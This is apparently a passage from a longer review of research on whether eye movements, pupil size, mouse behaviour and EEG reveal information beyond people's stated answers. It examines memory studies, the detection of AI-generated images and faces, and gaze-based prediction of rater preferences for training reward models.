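In almost every study of real and fake images, the two kinds of image look different, a problem that memory experiments can avoid. In *Graded expression of source memory revealed by analysis of gaze direction*, Talk, Antón-Méndez and Pennefather (2017) showed 24 students a series of 32 slides, each with two everyday objects in opposite quarters of the screen. Ten minutes later, the students saw one object at a time, repeated in all four quarters for three seconds. They then pointed to the quarter where the object had originally appeared, said they didn't know where it had been, or said the object was new. The display was the same in every quarter, so any preference for the correct one had to come from memory.

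On 139 trials, a student recognised the object but pointed to the wrong place. On those trials they looked most at the quarter they went on to choose, as we would expect if gaze follows judgement. But they also looked more at the correct quarter than at the other two. When they said they didn't know where the object had been, their gaze tended to move towards the correct quarter after about two seconds.

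Talk and colleagues do not claim that this memory was unconscious. A student may have considered two quarters, been unsure, and picked the wrong one. To test this possibility, Antón-Méndez, Talk and Johnston (2019), in *Gaze direction reveals implicit item and source memory in older adults*, repeated the experiment with 24 people aged 55 to 86 and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 9. In the 226 trials where participants chose the wrong quarter, they looked at the correct quarter about as much as at the one they chose. They also favoured the correct quarter when they said the object was new, which the students had not done.

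Antón-Méndez and colleagues reasoned that if participants were consciously torn between two places, the less confident ones should have looked more at the correct quarter. When participants gave the right location, the more confident ones looked more at the correct quarter (a correlation of 0.45). When they gave the wrong location, the correlation was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers conclude that eye movements drew on a memory that participants could not report.

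The missing correlation is weak support for that conclusion, because the participants rated their confidence in the place they had chosen, and a person can be fairly confident of one place while still considering another. A more direct test would be to ask for a second guess. After a wrong answer, three of the four quarters remain, so people with no further memory would choose the right one a third of the time. If the participants did much better than that, they could report the memory after all but had no chance to do so in their first answer.

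Càmara and Fuentemilla (2014) raise the same issue in *Accessing forgotten memory traces from long-term memory via visual movements*. Their participants learned about 40 combinations of a sound, a picture and one of four locations. At the test, a sound played and the participants searched four empty squares for the place where its picture had been. When they said they had forgotten the location, they still spent 30.5% of the time looking at the correct square, compared with 25% expected by chance. In a second experiment, participants could say how sure they were. Those who were certain they had forgotten made 27.1% of their fixations on the correct square and spent 26.3% of their time there. Only the share of fixations was significantly above chance, on a one-tailed test.

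These participants only said whether they remembered the location and never had to pick a square. A cautious person may say no while having a fair idea. A forced choice would remove that caution, and someone who claims to have forgotten a location might then guess it correctly more often than chance. Gaze therefore contained more information than the yes-or-no report, but may not have contained more than a forced guess would.

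Psychologists disagree about whether gaze can reflect memory without awareness. A 2009 experiment by Hannula and Ranganath suggests that it can. According to *Eye Movements Actively Reinstate Spatiotemporal Mnemonic Content*, their participants saw a scene and then several familiar faces, and looked disproportionately at the face they had earlier seen with that scene. This preference correlated with activity in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, whether or not the participants could identify the right face.

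Urgolites, Smith and Squire found the opposite in patients with memory impairments, who showed no preference for the right item on trials without signs of conscious memory, such as low-confidence trials. Antón-Méndez and colleagues respond that Urgolites and colleagues added up looking time over the whole three seconds and so could have missed differences in timing. That is a reasonable worry, but it can't fully explain the disagreement, because Antón-Méndez and colleagues' own evidence includes a difference in total looking time between the correct quarter and the ones nobody chose, over nearly the same period.

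Gaze may also indicate the same answer a person gives, only earlier. In *Eye Movements Provide an Index of Veridical Memory for Temporal Order*, Pathman and Ghetti (2015) report two experiments with 76 people in which eye movements reflected the true order of past events seconds before participants gave their judgements. An early signal can be useful, but it may add no information once the person has answered.

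### When people look longer at the wrong answer

The memory results look different when there are only two options. Henin, Tefera and colleagues (2025), in *Saccades track visual associative memory processes with precision and sensitivity*, tested 30 patients with epilepsy and 14 healthy people. Participants studied pairs of objects, then saw one object at the top of the screen and two below it. The target was the lower object that belonged with the top one, and the other was a lure. Participants clicked on the one they thought belonged, with no time limit.

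They looked longer at the target when they chose correctly and at the lure when they chose wrongly. Trials with wrong answers also took longer, about 4.8 seconds compared with 3.8. The gaze pattern is what one would expect if gaze follows judgement, and using a mouse probably strengthened it, since people normally look at what they are about to click.

Henin and colleagues nevertheless report that eye movements predicted whether an answer was correct with "outstanding" accuracy. Their model reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.95. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct trial than to a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

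This does not mean that someone could mark the test from eye movements alone. The most important features in the model were the shares of time spent looking at the target and the lure, and calculating them requires knowing which object is the target. Anyone who knows that, and can see which object the person chose, already knows whether the answer is right. Without the answer key, the data only show which object the person looked at longer, and that mostly indicates which one they picked.

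Some of the features can be computed without an answer key. Henin and colleagues tested trial length alone, which can be measured without an eye tracker, and obtained an AUC of 0.73, with slower answers more likely to be wrong. This is useful information about the truth, but it comes from difficulty, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment with real and generated faces.

Paired comparisons have a limitation that the four-quarter experiments did not. In those experiments, Talk and colleagues could compare the correct quarter with two others that were neither correct nor chosen. With two options, the one a person wrongly rejects is always the correct one. If people glance at it, they may be drawn by some trace of the truth, or they may simply be comparing the options, as they also do when they choose correctly. Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart without a neutral third option,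 and developers who ask raters to choose between two AI outputs face the same difficulty.

### Radiologists' pupils and synthetic X-rays

The experiments so far used real images or ordinary pictures of objects. *GazeVaLM* (Wong, Tliba and colleagues, 2026) applies eye tracking to generated images. The researchers took 30 real chest X-rays and produced 30 synthetic ones from the accompanying written reports, using RoentGen, an image generator trained to make chest X-rays. Sixteen radiologists first described the medical findings in each image, without being told that any were synthetic. About ten days later, they were told that some were synthetic and classified each image as real or not. They were right 80.1% of the time.

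Where and how the radiologists looked barely differed between real and synthetic images. In the first task, they made an average of 73 fixations on real X-rays and 78 on synthetic ones. But their pupils differed clearly in both tasks:

| Pupil measure (tracker's own units) | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Average size, findings task | 275.4 | 229.4 |
| Change from baseline, findings task | +2.95 | −18.19 |
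| Average size, real-or-synthetic task | 237.4 | 205.9 |
| Change from baseline, real-or-synthetic task | −5.00 | −18.51 |

The radiologists' pupils would have responded the same way if the synthetic X-rays were just somewhat lighter than the real ones, and Wong and colleagues describe no attempt to match the images for brightness or correct for it. If the pupils were instead responding to something synthetic about the images before anyone had asked whether any were synthetic, this would be an excellent example of a signal that registers more than the rater reports.

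The size of the effect suggests a response to light. In the findings task, average pupil size was about 17% smaller for synthetic images than for real ones. If the tracker's units represent the pupil's area instead of its diameter, the difference in diameter is about 9%. Both figures are larger than the roughly 5% that Mathôt gives as the upper end for effects of attention and interpretation.

The comparison between tasks also suggests that the pupils did not reflect suspicion. If they had, the difference should have grown when the radiologists were actively looking for synthetic images. Instead it shrank from 46 units to about 32, and the change from baseline for synthetic images was almost identical in the two tasks. This comparison is only suggestive, because viewing times differed greatly, at 26.5 seconds per image in the first task and 8.9 in the second. The direction of the effect is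 another reason for doubt. Shi and colleagues found larger pupils for AI-generated videos than for real ones, while Wong and colleagues found smaller pupils for synthetic X-rays. A general reaction to artificial images should change pupil size in the same direction in both studies, whereas differences in brightness could easily produce these opposite results.

Wong and colleagues call pupil size a signature of "perceived authenticity". Their analysis doesn't support the word "perceived", because they sorted the pupil data by whether the images were real, not by what the radiologists thought. Data from the second task could be sorted by judgement. In that task, 16 radiologists judged 60 images each with 80.1% accuracy, which leaves about 190 mistakes. If pupils follow perception, they should be larger for synthetic images that a radiologist took for real than for those the radiologist recognised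 as synthetic. If the difference depends only on the image, pupils should be equally small in both cases, and the cause could be brightness or something more interesting.

The researchers have published the images, gaze recordings and judgements, so anyone can measure the brightness of each X-ray and check whether the difference remains after controlling for it. A reanalysis should also establish how many people the averages include, because the study description lists 16 radiologists but the results table lists 21 participants for the first task and 18 for the second.

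### Edited pictures and familiar-looking faces

A partly fake picture is wrong in a particular place, so it is more like an X-ray with a nodule. In *Unveiling the Truth*, Cartella, Cuculo and colleagues (2024) edited 100 photographs of rooms, streets and landscapes in three ways. They regenerated at least half of the picture, replaced one object with a generated object of the same kind, or gave an AI image editor a written instruction to replace an object. Twenty people looked at pictures for five seconds each and rated how real they seemed.

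Cartella and colleagues measured how widely people's gaze spread over each picture, using the entropy of the fixation map, which is low when everyone looks at the same few spots. Entropy was lower for all three kinds of edited picture than for the originals. The researchers suggest that people concentrate on details that seem unfamiliar.

Cartella and colleagues did not separate the pictures that people rated as real from those they rated as fake, so the difference in gaze may not be evidence that an edit attracts the eye even when the viewer doesn't notice it. Their viewers were trying to spot fakes and often succeeded, and someone who has found a badly drawn chair tends to keep looking at it. The differences between the kinds of edit fit that explanation. Gaze differed most from the originals for edits made by written instruction, which were the easiest to detect, and least for replaced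 objects, which were the hardest. Editing may also have left some pictures with fewer things to look at, which would concentrate gaze without anyone sensing that a picture was fake.

Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, looked for an implicit difference in memory rather than gaze. Fifty-four people rated the attractiveness of 32 faces, half of them AI-generated, without knowing that a memory test would follow. They then saw pairs of faces and picked the one they had seen before, with 72.9% accuracy for AI faces and 66.6% for real ones. Afterwards, they classified the faces as real or AI-generated with about 65% accuracy. Those who classified faces well were no better at remembering them, and the researchers suggest that participants may have been partly unaware of their memory advantage for AI faces.

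The advantage depends on which faces appeared together:

| Face seen before | New face beside it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 65.5% |
| Real | Real | 74.8% |
| AI | Real | 79.8% |
| Real | AI | 58.2% |

When both faces were of the same type, people did better with real faces. The advantage for AI faces came entirely from the mixed pairs, where people picked the AI face 79.8% of the time when it was the right answer and 41.8% of the time when it was the wrong one, or about 61% overall. They seem to have tended to feel they had seen the AI face before, which helped when they had but otherwise led to mistakes. Sulimani and colleagues similarly suggest that AI faces are easy to confuse because they resemble one another.

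This is a forced-choice bias towards a type of face rather than a side of the screen. It is still interesting here because it depends on whether a face is real, which people had not yet been asked about. It is unclear whether the bias goes beyond what they could report. The lack of a correlation shows only that people who classified faces well were not especially good at remembering them. To find a covert signal, one would have to check whether the AI faces that a person classified as real still seemed more familiar to that person than real faces did.

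### Brain activity and generated faces

The boldest claims about hidden knowledge come from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Moshel, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Are you for real?*, showed 22 students a rapid stream of pictures at 5 or 20 per second. Some were photographs of faces and others were generated by an early version of StyleGAN. The students' task was to press a button when a small circle in the middle changed colour. They learned only afterwards that half the pictures were fake.

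The researchers trained a program to tell from the EEG whether a student was looking at a real or a generated face. They tested it on faces it had not seen in training, so it could not succeed by memorising the response to a particular picture. It did better than chance, even for the most realistic generated faces. Schneider and Gilmore note in *Neural Signatures of Real and AI-Generated Face Perception* that telling the two apart became possible about 150 milliseconds after a face appeared. But people who saw the same faces for a fifth of a second were poor at telling real ones from the most realistic fakes. This contrast led to the University of Sydney's 2022 headline, *Your brain is better at busting deepfakes than you*.

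Chen, Stephani and colleagues (2024), in *Realness of face images can be decoded from non-linear modulation*, describe the EEG differences as present even when users did not consciously report them. But the researchers did not ask the students whose EEG they recorded to report anything. The answers came from a separate group of 200 online participants, so the experiment can't show that a particular person's brain activity correctly reflected a face's realness when that person's answer was wrong.

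The online participants' answers also contained more information than their accuracy suggests. They did worse than chance with the realistic fakes because they tended to call real faces fake and fake faces real, so reversing their answers would have given better-than-chance accuracy. They could evidently see some difference between the two kinds of face but misjudged what it meant. The EEG program had an advantage because the researchers trained it with the correct labels, while the online participants received no guidance on how to tell the faces apart.

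More recent generators produce the same reversal. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, participants called real photographs real 62% of the time, but called synthetic images of unfamiliar people real 80% of the time. If half the images are synthetic, those answers still carry a little information, about 0.03 bits, about which are which. A brain signal has to carry more than that to show that people perceive more than they report.

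In *Neural signatures of hyper-realistic AI-generated faces*, Proverbio and Dosaikina (2026) recorded EEG from 30 people, and analysed data from 26, as they viewed 440 real and generated faces. Participants only had to press a button when a face had a bluish tint. Several brain responses in the first half second were stronger for generated faces. A separate group judged 33% of the generated faces and 38% of the real ones to be artificial, so their answers hardly distinguished the two.

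Another group, who did not know that any of the faces were artificial, rated their attractiveness on a five-point scale. The generated faces averaged 3.12 and the real ones 2.31, and the group also rated the generated faces as more familiar. Proverbio and Dosaikina think the stronger brain responses reflect this attractiveness and familiarity, which come from the generated faces' averaged features. If so, people could report the difference behind the brain responses when researchers asked how attractive the faces were, but not when they asked which faces were artificial.

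If that explanation is right, the signal would not detect fakes in general, and an unusually attractive real person would produce a false alarm. Simple visual properties such as brightness could also mislead a decoder. Proverbio and Dosaikina matched brightness closely but not exactly. Moshel and colleagues included upside-down faces and a very fast stream of images to estimate how much such properties contribute. Chen and colleagues accounted for brightness and eye size and could still distinguish highly similar levels of realism, but they studied only ten people and used faces that ranged from cartoons to photographs.

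Brain activity can also separate real faces from other kinds of imitation. *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks* (Fitzpatrick, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compared brain responses to images of real people, lifelike robots and people in realistic silicone masks. The average responses showed no convincing difference. But a multivariate analysis, which uses the pattern across many sensors at once, as Moshel and colleagues' program did, distinguished the imitations from the real faces at about 100 to 200 milliseconds and again at about 600. Thomas Carlson, one of Moshel's co-authors, thinks the "fingerprints" that computer programs leave in the faces they generate may help detect fakes. Silicone masks have no such fingerprints, so the brain must be responding to something else there, and a decoder trained on one kind of imitation may fail on another.

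### Where a signal can do better than the answer

Missed nodules and misremembered locations remain the most convincing cases, and both involve a definite place to look. Wu and Wolfe describe a case without one. Radiologists who see a mammogram for as little as a quarter of a second can tell better than chance whether it is abnormal, but they do no better than chance when asked to mark the suspicious spot. They can even detect the abnormality when shown only the healthy breast of a woman who has cancer in the other one, seemingly from something in the overall texture. Here the radiologist's answer contains the information, but there is no particular spot where an eye tracker could find it.

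The observers also knew what they were looking for. The radiologists had trained for years, and the participants in the memory experiments had studied the objects minutes earlier. Something observers are not looking for can fail to hold their gaze even when it is conspicuous. In another experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, 24 radiologists searched chest scans for nodules, and the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists missed it. Their gaze rested on the gorilla for an average of 329 milliseconds, well short of the 600-millisecond threshold for a decision error, so gaze duration would not have revealed that anything was wrong.

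The signal could also differ from the answer in many ways. A radiologist gives one verdict on a film but looks at dozens of places, and a participant who points to one quarter of the screen can still divide their gaze among the other three. A record of which of two options someone looked at last can differ from the answer in far fewer ways. For the rater who picked the wrong Suez answer, the four digits of the date would be the equivalent of a nodule, and only a rater with some idea of when the canal opened would have a reason to linger on them.

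## The view that implicit signals are useful evidence of preference and confidence

Many developers want to know which answer a rater prefers and how sure the rater is. Gaze is useful for this if it follows the rater's judgement, even if it doesn't linger on errors such as a wrong date. In matters of taste, there is no truth for gaze to track.

The usefulness of a signal then depends on whether the developer already has a label. If a user reads a chatbot's answer and leaves without rating it, even a rough guess at what they thought of it is worth having, as long as it is more accurate than chance and than what a model could guess from the text. If a paid rater has already recorded a rating, there is no point in predicting it, so the signal would have to supply something else, such as how much the rater hesitated.

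### Choosing between AI images

Papadopoulos and colleagues, at Columbia University, studied both preference and confidence. Thirty people each made 60 choices, 1,800 in all, from a pool of 150 image pairs. On each trial they saw a text description and two AI-generated images based on it, and pressed an arrow key for the one they preferred. They had no time limit and no instructions about what makes an image better. After each choice they rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The researchers had removed pairs with severe flaws, so most choices were fairly subtle, and people took 11 seconds per choice on average.

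Participants' gaze showed the usual cascade toward the image they chose, starting about a second before the key press. When they pressed the key, they were looking at that image about 80% of the time.

The researchers then calculated 23 gaze features for each trial and used logistic regression to predict the choice, always testing on people whose data the model had not seen:

| Gaze features | Choices predicted correctly |
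|---|---|
| All 23 | 75.1% |
| Last fixation only | 76% |
| All except the last fixation | 67.6% |

The other 22 features therefore added no predictive value beyond the last fixation, which was also the most important feature in Knopp and colleagues' study of people viewing walking figures. The first fixation predicted no better than chance.

Predictions with these accuracies give much less information about the choice than the key press, which gives one bit. A prediction that is right 76% of the time gives about 0.2 bits, and one that is right 67.6% of the time gives about 0.09, if mistakes are equally common on both sides. People looked longer at the image they chose, but only by 0.17 seconds (2.30 versus 2.13). The difference was consistent from person to person, so it is easy to detect in averages over 60 trials, but it is weak evidence of the choice in a single trial.

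Papadopoulos and colleagues themselves say that training reward models on gaze alone may be premature. The gaze cascade starts only a second before the key press, so a developer might as well use the key press instead.

They are more optimistic about confidence. They combined the low and medium ratings into one "uncertain" category and tried to distinguish it from high confidence. Always guessing the more common category would have been right 55% of the time. Predictions based on how many times people's eyes switched between the two images were right 66.1% of the time, compared with 58.1% for response time and 62.4% for all the gaze features together.

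The advantage of switches over response time is smaller than those percentages suggest. Accuracy depends on the threshold a model uses to separate confident from uncertain. The AUC, which does not depend on that threshold, was 0.70 for switches and 0.66 for response time. Still, longer trials don't fully explain the switching, because people also switched more often per second when they were unsure (0.38 times) than when they were highly confident (0.31 times).

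Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest giving confident judgements more weight when training a reward model, and either leaving out uncertain ones or having them reviewed. The idea is sensible, but the experiment can't show whether it would improve the labels, because there was no ground truth and a hesitant choice between two good pictures isn't a mistake. The same data could partly test the idea. At least ten people judged each pair, so one could check whether people who switched their gaze less agreed more with everyone else. It would also be worth comparing gaze with self-reported confidence, which participants gave with one extra key press.

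### Reading chatbot answers at home

Chang and colleagues wanted to know what is possible with ordinary webcams and mice, without a laboratory's good eye tracker or a researcher nearby. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept data from 59 of them. Each worker picked a topic from a list of Wikipedia titles, which the researchers had chosen to be familiar by name but not well known, and asked chatbots at least three questions about it. In the side-by-side version, the worker saw answers from two of four chatbots and said which was better.

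From 695 such comparisons, the researchers calculated how long each worker's gaze and mouse had stayed on each answer, how far into it they had got, and where they were at different times. They used these measures, along with simple ones such as the length of the answers, to train a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. For comparison, they also predicted preferences from the text of the question and answers:

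| Basis of the prediction | Comparisons predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Text, judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extra training | 53.0% |
| Text, judged by a small language model trained on the workers' choices | 55.5% |
| Gaze, without the mouse | 60.9% |
| Mouse, without gaze | 62.7% |
| Mouse and gaze | 64.2% |

The text models were barely better than chance at predicting which answer a worker would prefer. Chang and colleagues explain that all four chatbots write competent answers, and people who don't know a topic well rarely spot errors. These conditions favour the view, because workers' behaviour gave some indication of their preference when the text gave little. One useful measure was how far the worker had read, since people tended to finish answers they liked.

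The improvement from 55% to 64% is probably overstated. The researchers chose the 50 most useful measures by training on all the comparisons, including those later used to test the forest. A forest that used every measure was right 60.7% of the time. The gain over text is then about five percentage points instead of nine, which is still a real improvement.

The mouse may have done well because of the page's design. Long answers didn't fit in their boxes, so workers had to put the mouse over an answer and scroll to keep reading it. With short answers, which needed little scrolling, mouse and gaze were only weakly correlated, and the forest relied more on gaze. If both answers scrolled together, mouse position might be a much weaker sign of which one someone is reading. Webcam gaze is also noisier than laboratory gaze, so these results don't show that a mouse is better than a good eye tracker.

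### Training on the predictions

Chang and colleagues went a step further and used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. They first trained each model to imitate the chatbots' answers. They then trained it with a variant of DPO that emphasises the pairs about which the predictor is most confident. Another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, compared answers to 300 questions from before and after this second stage and scored them from 1 to 10:

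| Source of the preferences | Average gain in score |
|---|---|
| Workers' actual choices | 0.11 |
| Predictions from text | 0.12 |
| Predictions from gaze, without the mouse | 0.11 |
| Predictions from the mouse, without gaze | 0.35 |
| Predictions from mouse and gaze | 0.19 |

Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05. Adding gaze to the mouse data produced the experiment's most accurate predictor of raters' preferences, 1.5 percentage points better than mouse data alone, but cut the gain from training almost in half. Chang and colleagues suspect that the predictor had learned noise from the webcam data, which hurt the models' longer answers most.

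Predictions from workers' mouse movements matched their actual choices only 63% of the time, yet training on the predictions improved the scores three times as much as training on the choices. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the predictor's confidence estimates for each pair, which the workers' choices lacked. Because of this, they trained on the choices with ordinary DPO instead of the variant, so both the method and the data differed. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking workers how confident they are and using the same method for both datasets.

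The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, could also be part of the explanation. It has its own preferences, and where the predictions differed from the workers' choices, they may have been closer to those preferences. A higher score would then show that the trained models' outputs match GPT-4.1 mini's preferences better, whether or not the workers would have agreed.

To check the automatic scores, the researchers asked crowdworkers to evaluate the answers that Llama 3.2 3B, one of the eight models, gave to 30 questions. Two workers evaluated each answer. As a small test of factual accuracy, each worker picked one specific claim from the answer, searched the web for evidence about it, and estimated how many errors the whole answer contained.

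After training on predictions from mouse and gaze data, the model's answers seemed more factual than before in 28.3% of judgements and less factual in 16.7%. With two judgements for each question, that works out at 17 judgements in favour and 10 against, with 33 ties. The average improvement in factuality was 0.18 points, which was not statistically significant, but the gains in relevance and overall quality were.

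Even if the factual improvement is real, it may not mean that the model got better at telling true from false. The workers also rated the new answers 0.18 points less informative, though this difference was not significant either, and an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. The researchers tested the version trained on mouse and gaze together, so we don't know how the mouse-only version, which had the best automatic scores, would have done. They also did not test whether people's gaze or mouse movements had differed between accurate and inaccurate answers, a difference the Suez example requires.

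### Slower reading of rejected answers

Chang and colleagues' workers spent more time on answers they liked, but a laboratory study seems to show the opposite. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the gaze of 24 people as they read pairs of chatbot answers, one answer at a time, and then picked the better one. The 360 pairs came from OpenAssistant, a large collection of conversations that volunteers had written and ranked. Readers spent more time per word on the rejected answers, looked at each word more often, and made longer first fixations. These differences were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

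The two findings are compatible because they concern different measures. The preferred answers in the laboratory study were also longer, so someone could spend less time on each word and still spend more time on the whole answer. But a developer who treats longer looking as approval could infer the opposite of what the rater prefers by choosing the wrong measure.

For this analysis, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues kept the original OpenAssistant labels because they wanted to study the labels that developers would actually use for training. "Rejected" therefore means rejected by the original annotators, not by the person whose eyes were tracked, so the result connects one person's reading with other people's preferences. The rejected answers may simply have been harder to read.

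A further comparison gives that explanation some support. The researchers repeated the analysis with synthetic gaze, which consisted of a language model's predictions of how long people would look at each word. Rejected answers again had longer reading times and first fixations, though the difference in reading time was smaller. A program that predicts gaze from text has no preference between the answers, so any difference it produces must come from the wording. In the 107 pairs where all three readers agreed, the differences were still significant in the recorded gaze but not in the synthetic gaze. This is the right kind of comparison to make, but with so few pairs it is only weak evidence that real gaze reflects something beyond the wording.

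### Gaze without a reader

Recording gaze is expensive, and most existing preference datasets don't include any. *GazeReward*, a method that Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, introduced, avoids this problem by using only synthetic gaze. It has four steps:

1. A gaze predictor receives a question and an answer. It has learned from recordings of people reading ordinary texts, and it estimates how long a typical reader would look at each token, meaning a word or part of a word. One of the two predictors the researchers tried also estimates other measures, such as the number of fixations.
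2. A small neural network converts these estimates into vectors of the same length as the ones the reward model uses to represent tokens.
3. The program either places the gaze vectors in front of the text, between special markers, or adds each one to the vector of the corresponding token.
4. The reward model scores the combined input and learns from pairs of answers in the usual way. The gaze predictor doesn't change during this training.

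The researchers tested this on OpenAssistant and on HelpSteer2, another set of answers that people had rated. They counted a prediction as correct if the reward model gave the preferred answer the higher score. The table compares reward models that received only text with the best version that also received synthetic gaze:

| Reward model built on | OpenAssistant, text only | With synthetic gaze | HelpSteer2, text only | With synthetic gaze |
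|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 53.3% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 54.1% | 58.7% |

Picking the best version slightly overstates the method's advantage, but every version did better than text alone. The largest gain was on RewardBench, a separate test for reward models, where Mistral's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 60.5%. The text-only model was a weak baseline there because it did worse than chance.

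Lopez-Cardona and colleagues describe the synthetic gaze as artificial implicit feedback. The gaze predictor takes no input from the rater, so if two people disagree about the same pair of answers, it produces the same numbers for both. Those numbers can't show whether either person hesitated or half remembered the right date.

The same point holds in the notation of mutual information. Let X be the text of the question and answers, and let G be the synthetic gaze. A fixed program computes G from X, so anyone who has X can work out G exactly. It follows that

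I(Z; G | X) = 0

for any Z at all, including a particular rater's preference, the rater's confidence and the truth. With recorded gaze, it is an open question whether this quantity is zero. With synthetic gaze, it is zero by construction. For the two Suez answers, the predictor would estimate how long a typical reader looks at "1859" and at "1869". The estimates would probably be almost identical, and they would be the same whether or not the rater knew anything about canals.

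Synthetic gaze is predicted from the text, so it contains no information that isn't already there. Any improvement it brings to a reward model comes from presenting the text in a more convenient form. The reward model could work out for itself which words are long, rare or surprising, but it may not manage to do so from the six thousand or so pairs in each of these training sets. The gaze predictor has already learned something about this from other data.

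GazeReward's improvement in accuracy may not come from human reading, because it adds a trainable network and extra inputs that the text-only models lack. A good control would keep the network but feed it reading times shuffled between tokens, or just the length and frequency of each word. If accuracy rose as much with those inputs, the improvement would not depend on human reading.

A more recent version of the method gives some evidence on this. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, start from the fact that readers take in more than the word they are looking at. In English, they pick up useful information from about 3 or 4 letter spaces to the left of the point of fixation and 14 or 15 to the right. GazeReward gives each token only its own predicted reading time. Lee and colleagues spread that time over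 the neighbouring tokens before passing it on. A token at distance d from the one being looked at gets a weight of

exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how far the time spreads. With σ = 1, the next token gets about 61% of the central token's weight and the one after that about 14%. There is one σ for the left side and another for the right, and the reward model learns both during training. The program then scales the weights so that the total reading time stays the same, and adds up what each token receives from all the others.

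On OpenAssistant, this raised the accuracy of a reward model built on Llama 3 8B Instruct from 68.4% to 74.7% when the gaze vectors came before the text. Adding them to the token vectors instead raised accuracy by only 1.6 points. Accuracy rose from 59.5% to 62.6% on HelpSteer2 and from 65.7% to 74.2% on a third dataset, UltraFeedback. The baseline in all these comparisons is a model that used GazeReward's original form of synthetic gaze, not one that received only text.

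Lee and colleagues also tried several ways of spreading the reading time, using Llama 3 8B:

| How the reading time spreads | Accuracy on OpenAssistant |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 69.2% |
| Evenly, over one token to the left and four to the right | 70.2% |
| Fixed curve, four times as wide on the right | 71.5% |
| Learned curve, equally wide on both sides | 74.2% |
| Learned curve, with separate widths for each side | 74.8% |

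Modelling the lopsided shape of human attention made a difference of only 0.6 points, less than the typical variation between training runs. It should have mattered much more if the improvement came from imitating human readers. On HelpSteer2, the reward model learned a wider spread on the left, the reverse of the human pattern. Smoothing seems to have helped by making accuracy more consistent between runs. The standard deviation was 4.9 points without smoothing, compared with 1.3 for the learned curve with separate widths. Lee and colleagues suggest that unsmoothed estimates give errors on single tokens too much influence.

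The most informative result is the largest gain, 8.5 points on UltraFeedback. The ratings in that dataset come from an AI model, so there was no human rater whose attention the synthetic gaze could have reflected.

Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, also used predicted gaze in the later stage of RLHF, to decide which tokens should get credit for an answer's score. Training reached its final level faster than without gaze, and that level was the same or slightly higher. One would expect this from an input that makes the text easier to learn from but adds no new information about it.

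### Measuring success by the right answer

Almost every result in this part of the literature measures agreement with a preference:

| Study | Source of the signal | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Recorded gaze | Matching the viewer's own choice or stated confidence |
| Chang and colleagues | Recorded gaze and mouse | Matching the reader's own choice, then higher scores from GPT-4.1 mini and crowdworkers |
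| OASST-ETC, by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | Recorded gaze | A difference between answers that other people had preferred and rejected |
| GazeReward, by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | Gaze predicted from text | Matching the preferences in a dataset |
| Lee and colleagues | Gaze predicted from text | Matching the preferences in a dataset, some of them from an AI model |

Of these, only Chang and colleagues' web search directly checked factual accuracy. *The Pupil Becomes the Master* (Kiegeland et al., 2024) used eye-tracking feedback with DPO to make a language model write with a chosen sentiment, which is not a matter of accuracy either. Two other experiments did have fixed right answers.

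One concerned grammar. Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025), in *AlEYEgnment*, used recordings from 38 people who had read sentences from 153 pairs, each consisting of a grammatical sentence and a faulty version of it. They trained a language model with DPO to prefer the grammatical one, and added a term that pushed the model's internal representations of the two sentences apart. The more differently people had read the two sentences, the harder the push. The model then had to classify new sentences, without any gaze data:

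| Training | Similar sentences | Less familiar sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 76.6% | 72.9% |
| DPO on text only | 72.6% | 67.2% |
| DPO with the push, ignoring gaze | 76.2% | 73.7% |
| DPO with the push, based on recorded gaze | 80.2% | 79.3% |

Recorded gaze therefore seems to have helped the model give answers that matched the dataset's labels. Adding synthetic gaze for 30 more pairs made almost no difference compared with the most similar version without it. But the training data already specified which sentence in each pair was grammatical. Gaze only determined how strongly training pushed the model toward that sentence, and it may have helped just by making the push stronger on average. Bondar and colleagues could test this by shuffling the gaze measurements between pairs. If shuffled gaze worked equally well, the benefit would not depend on readers' reactions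 to particular errors.

A study from Princeton included a control of that kind. Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, recorded 7,109 trials in which people answered questions about charts, counted objects, or searched for something in a crowded picture. These people were solving problems, not rating AI outputs. A large AI model then wrote step-by-step solutions that pointed to places in each image, with the recorded fixations as a guide. After filtering out solutions with wrong answers, the researchers used the rest to train a smaller model, and tested it on six benchmarks with known answers:

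| Use of gaze in the written solutions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 64.2% |
| As a guide, which the large model could depart from | 65.3% |
| A reasoning step for every fixation | 55.9% |
| A reasoning step for every fixation, with fixations shuffled between examples | 55.8% |

Gaze improved accuracy by about one percentage point when used as a loose guide. When the solutions had to include every fixation, accuracy fell equally sharply whether or not the fixations belonged to the right image. Sarch and colleagues point out that people look back at things partly because their memory is limited, a habit a model doesn't need to copy.

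The researchers then continued training both models with rewards for correct answers and no gaze data. The model that had learned with gaze as a guide and the one that had learned without it both reached 68.8% accuracy, although the gaze-guided model still pointed to places closer to where people had looked than the other model did.

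## Does gaze shape a choice or follow it?

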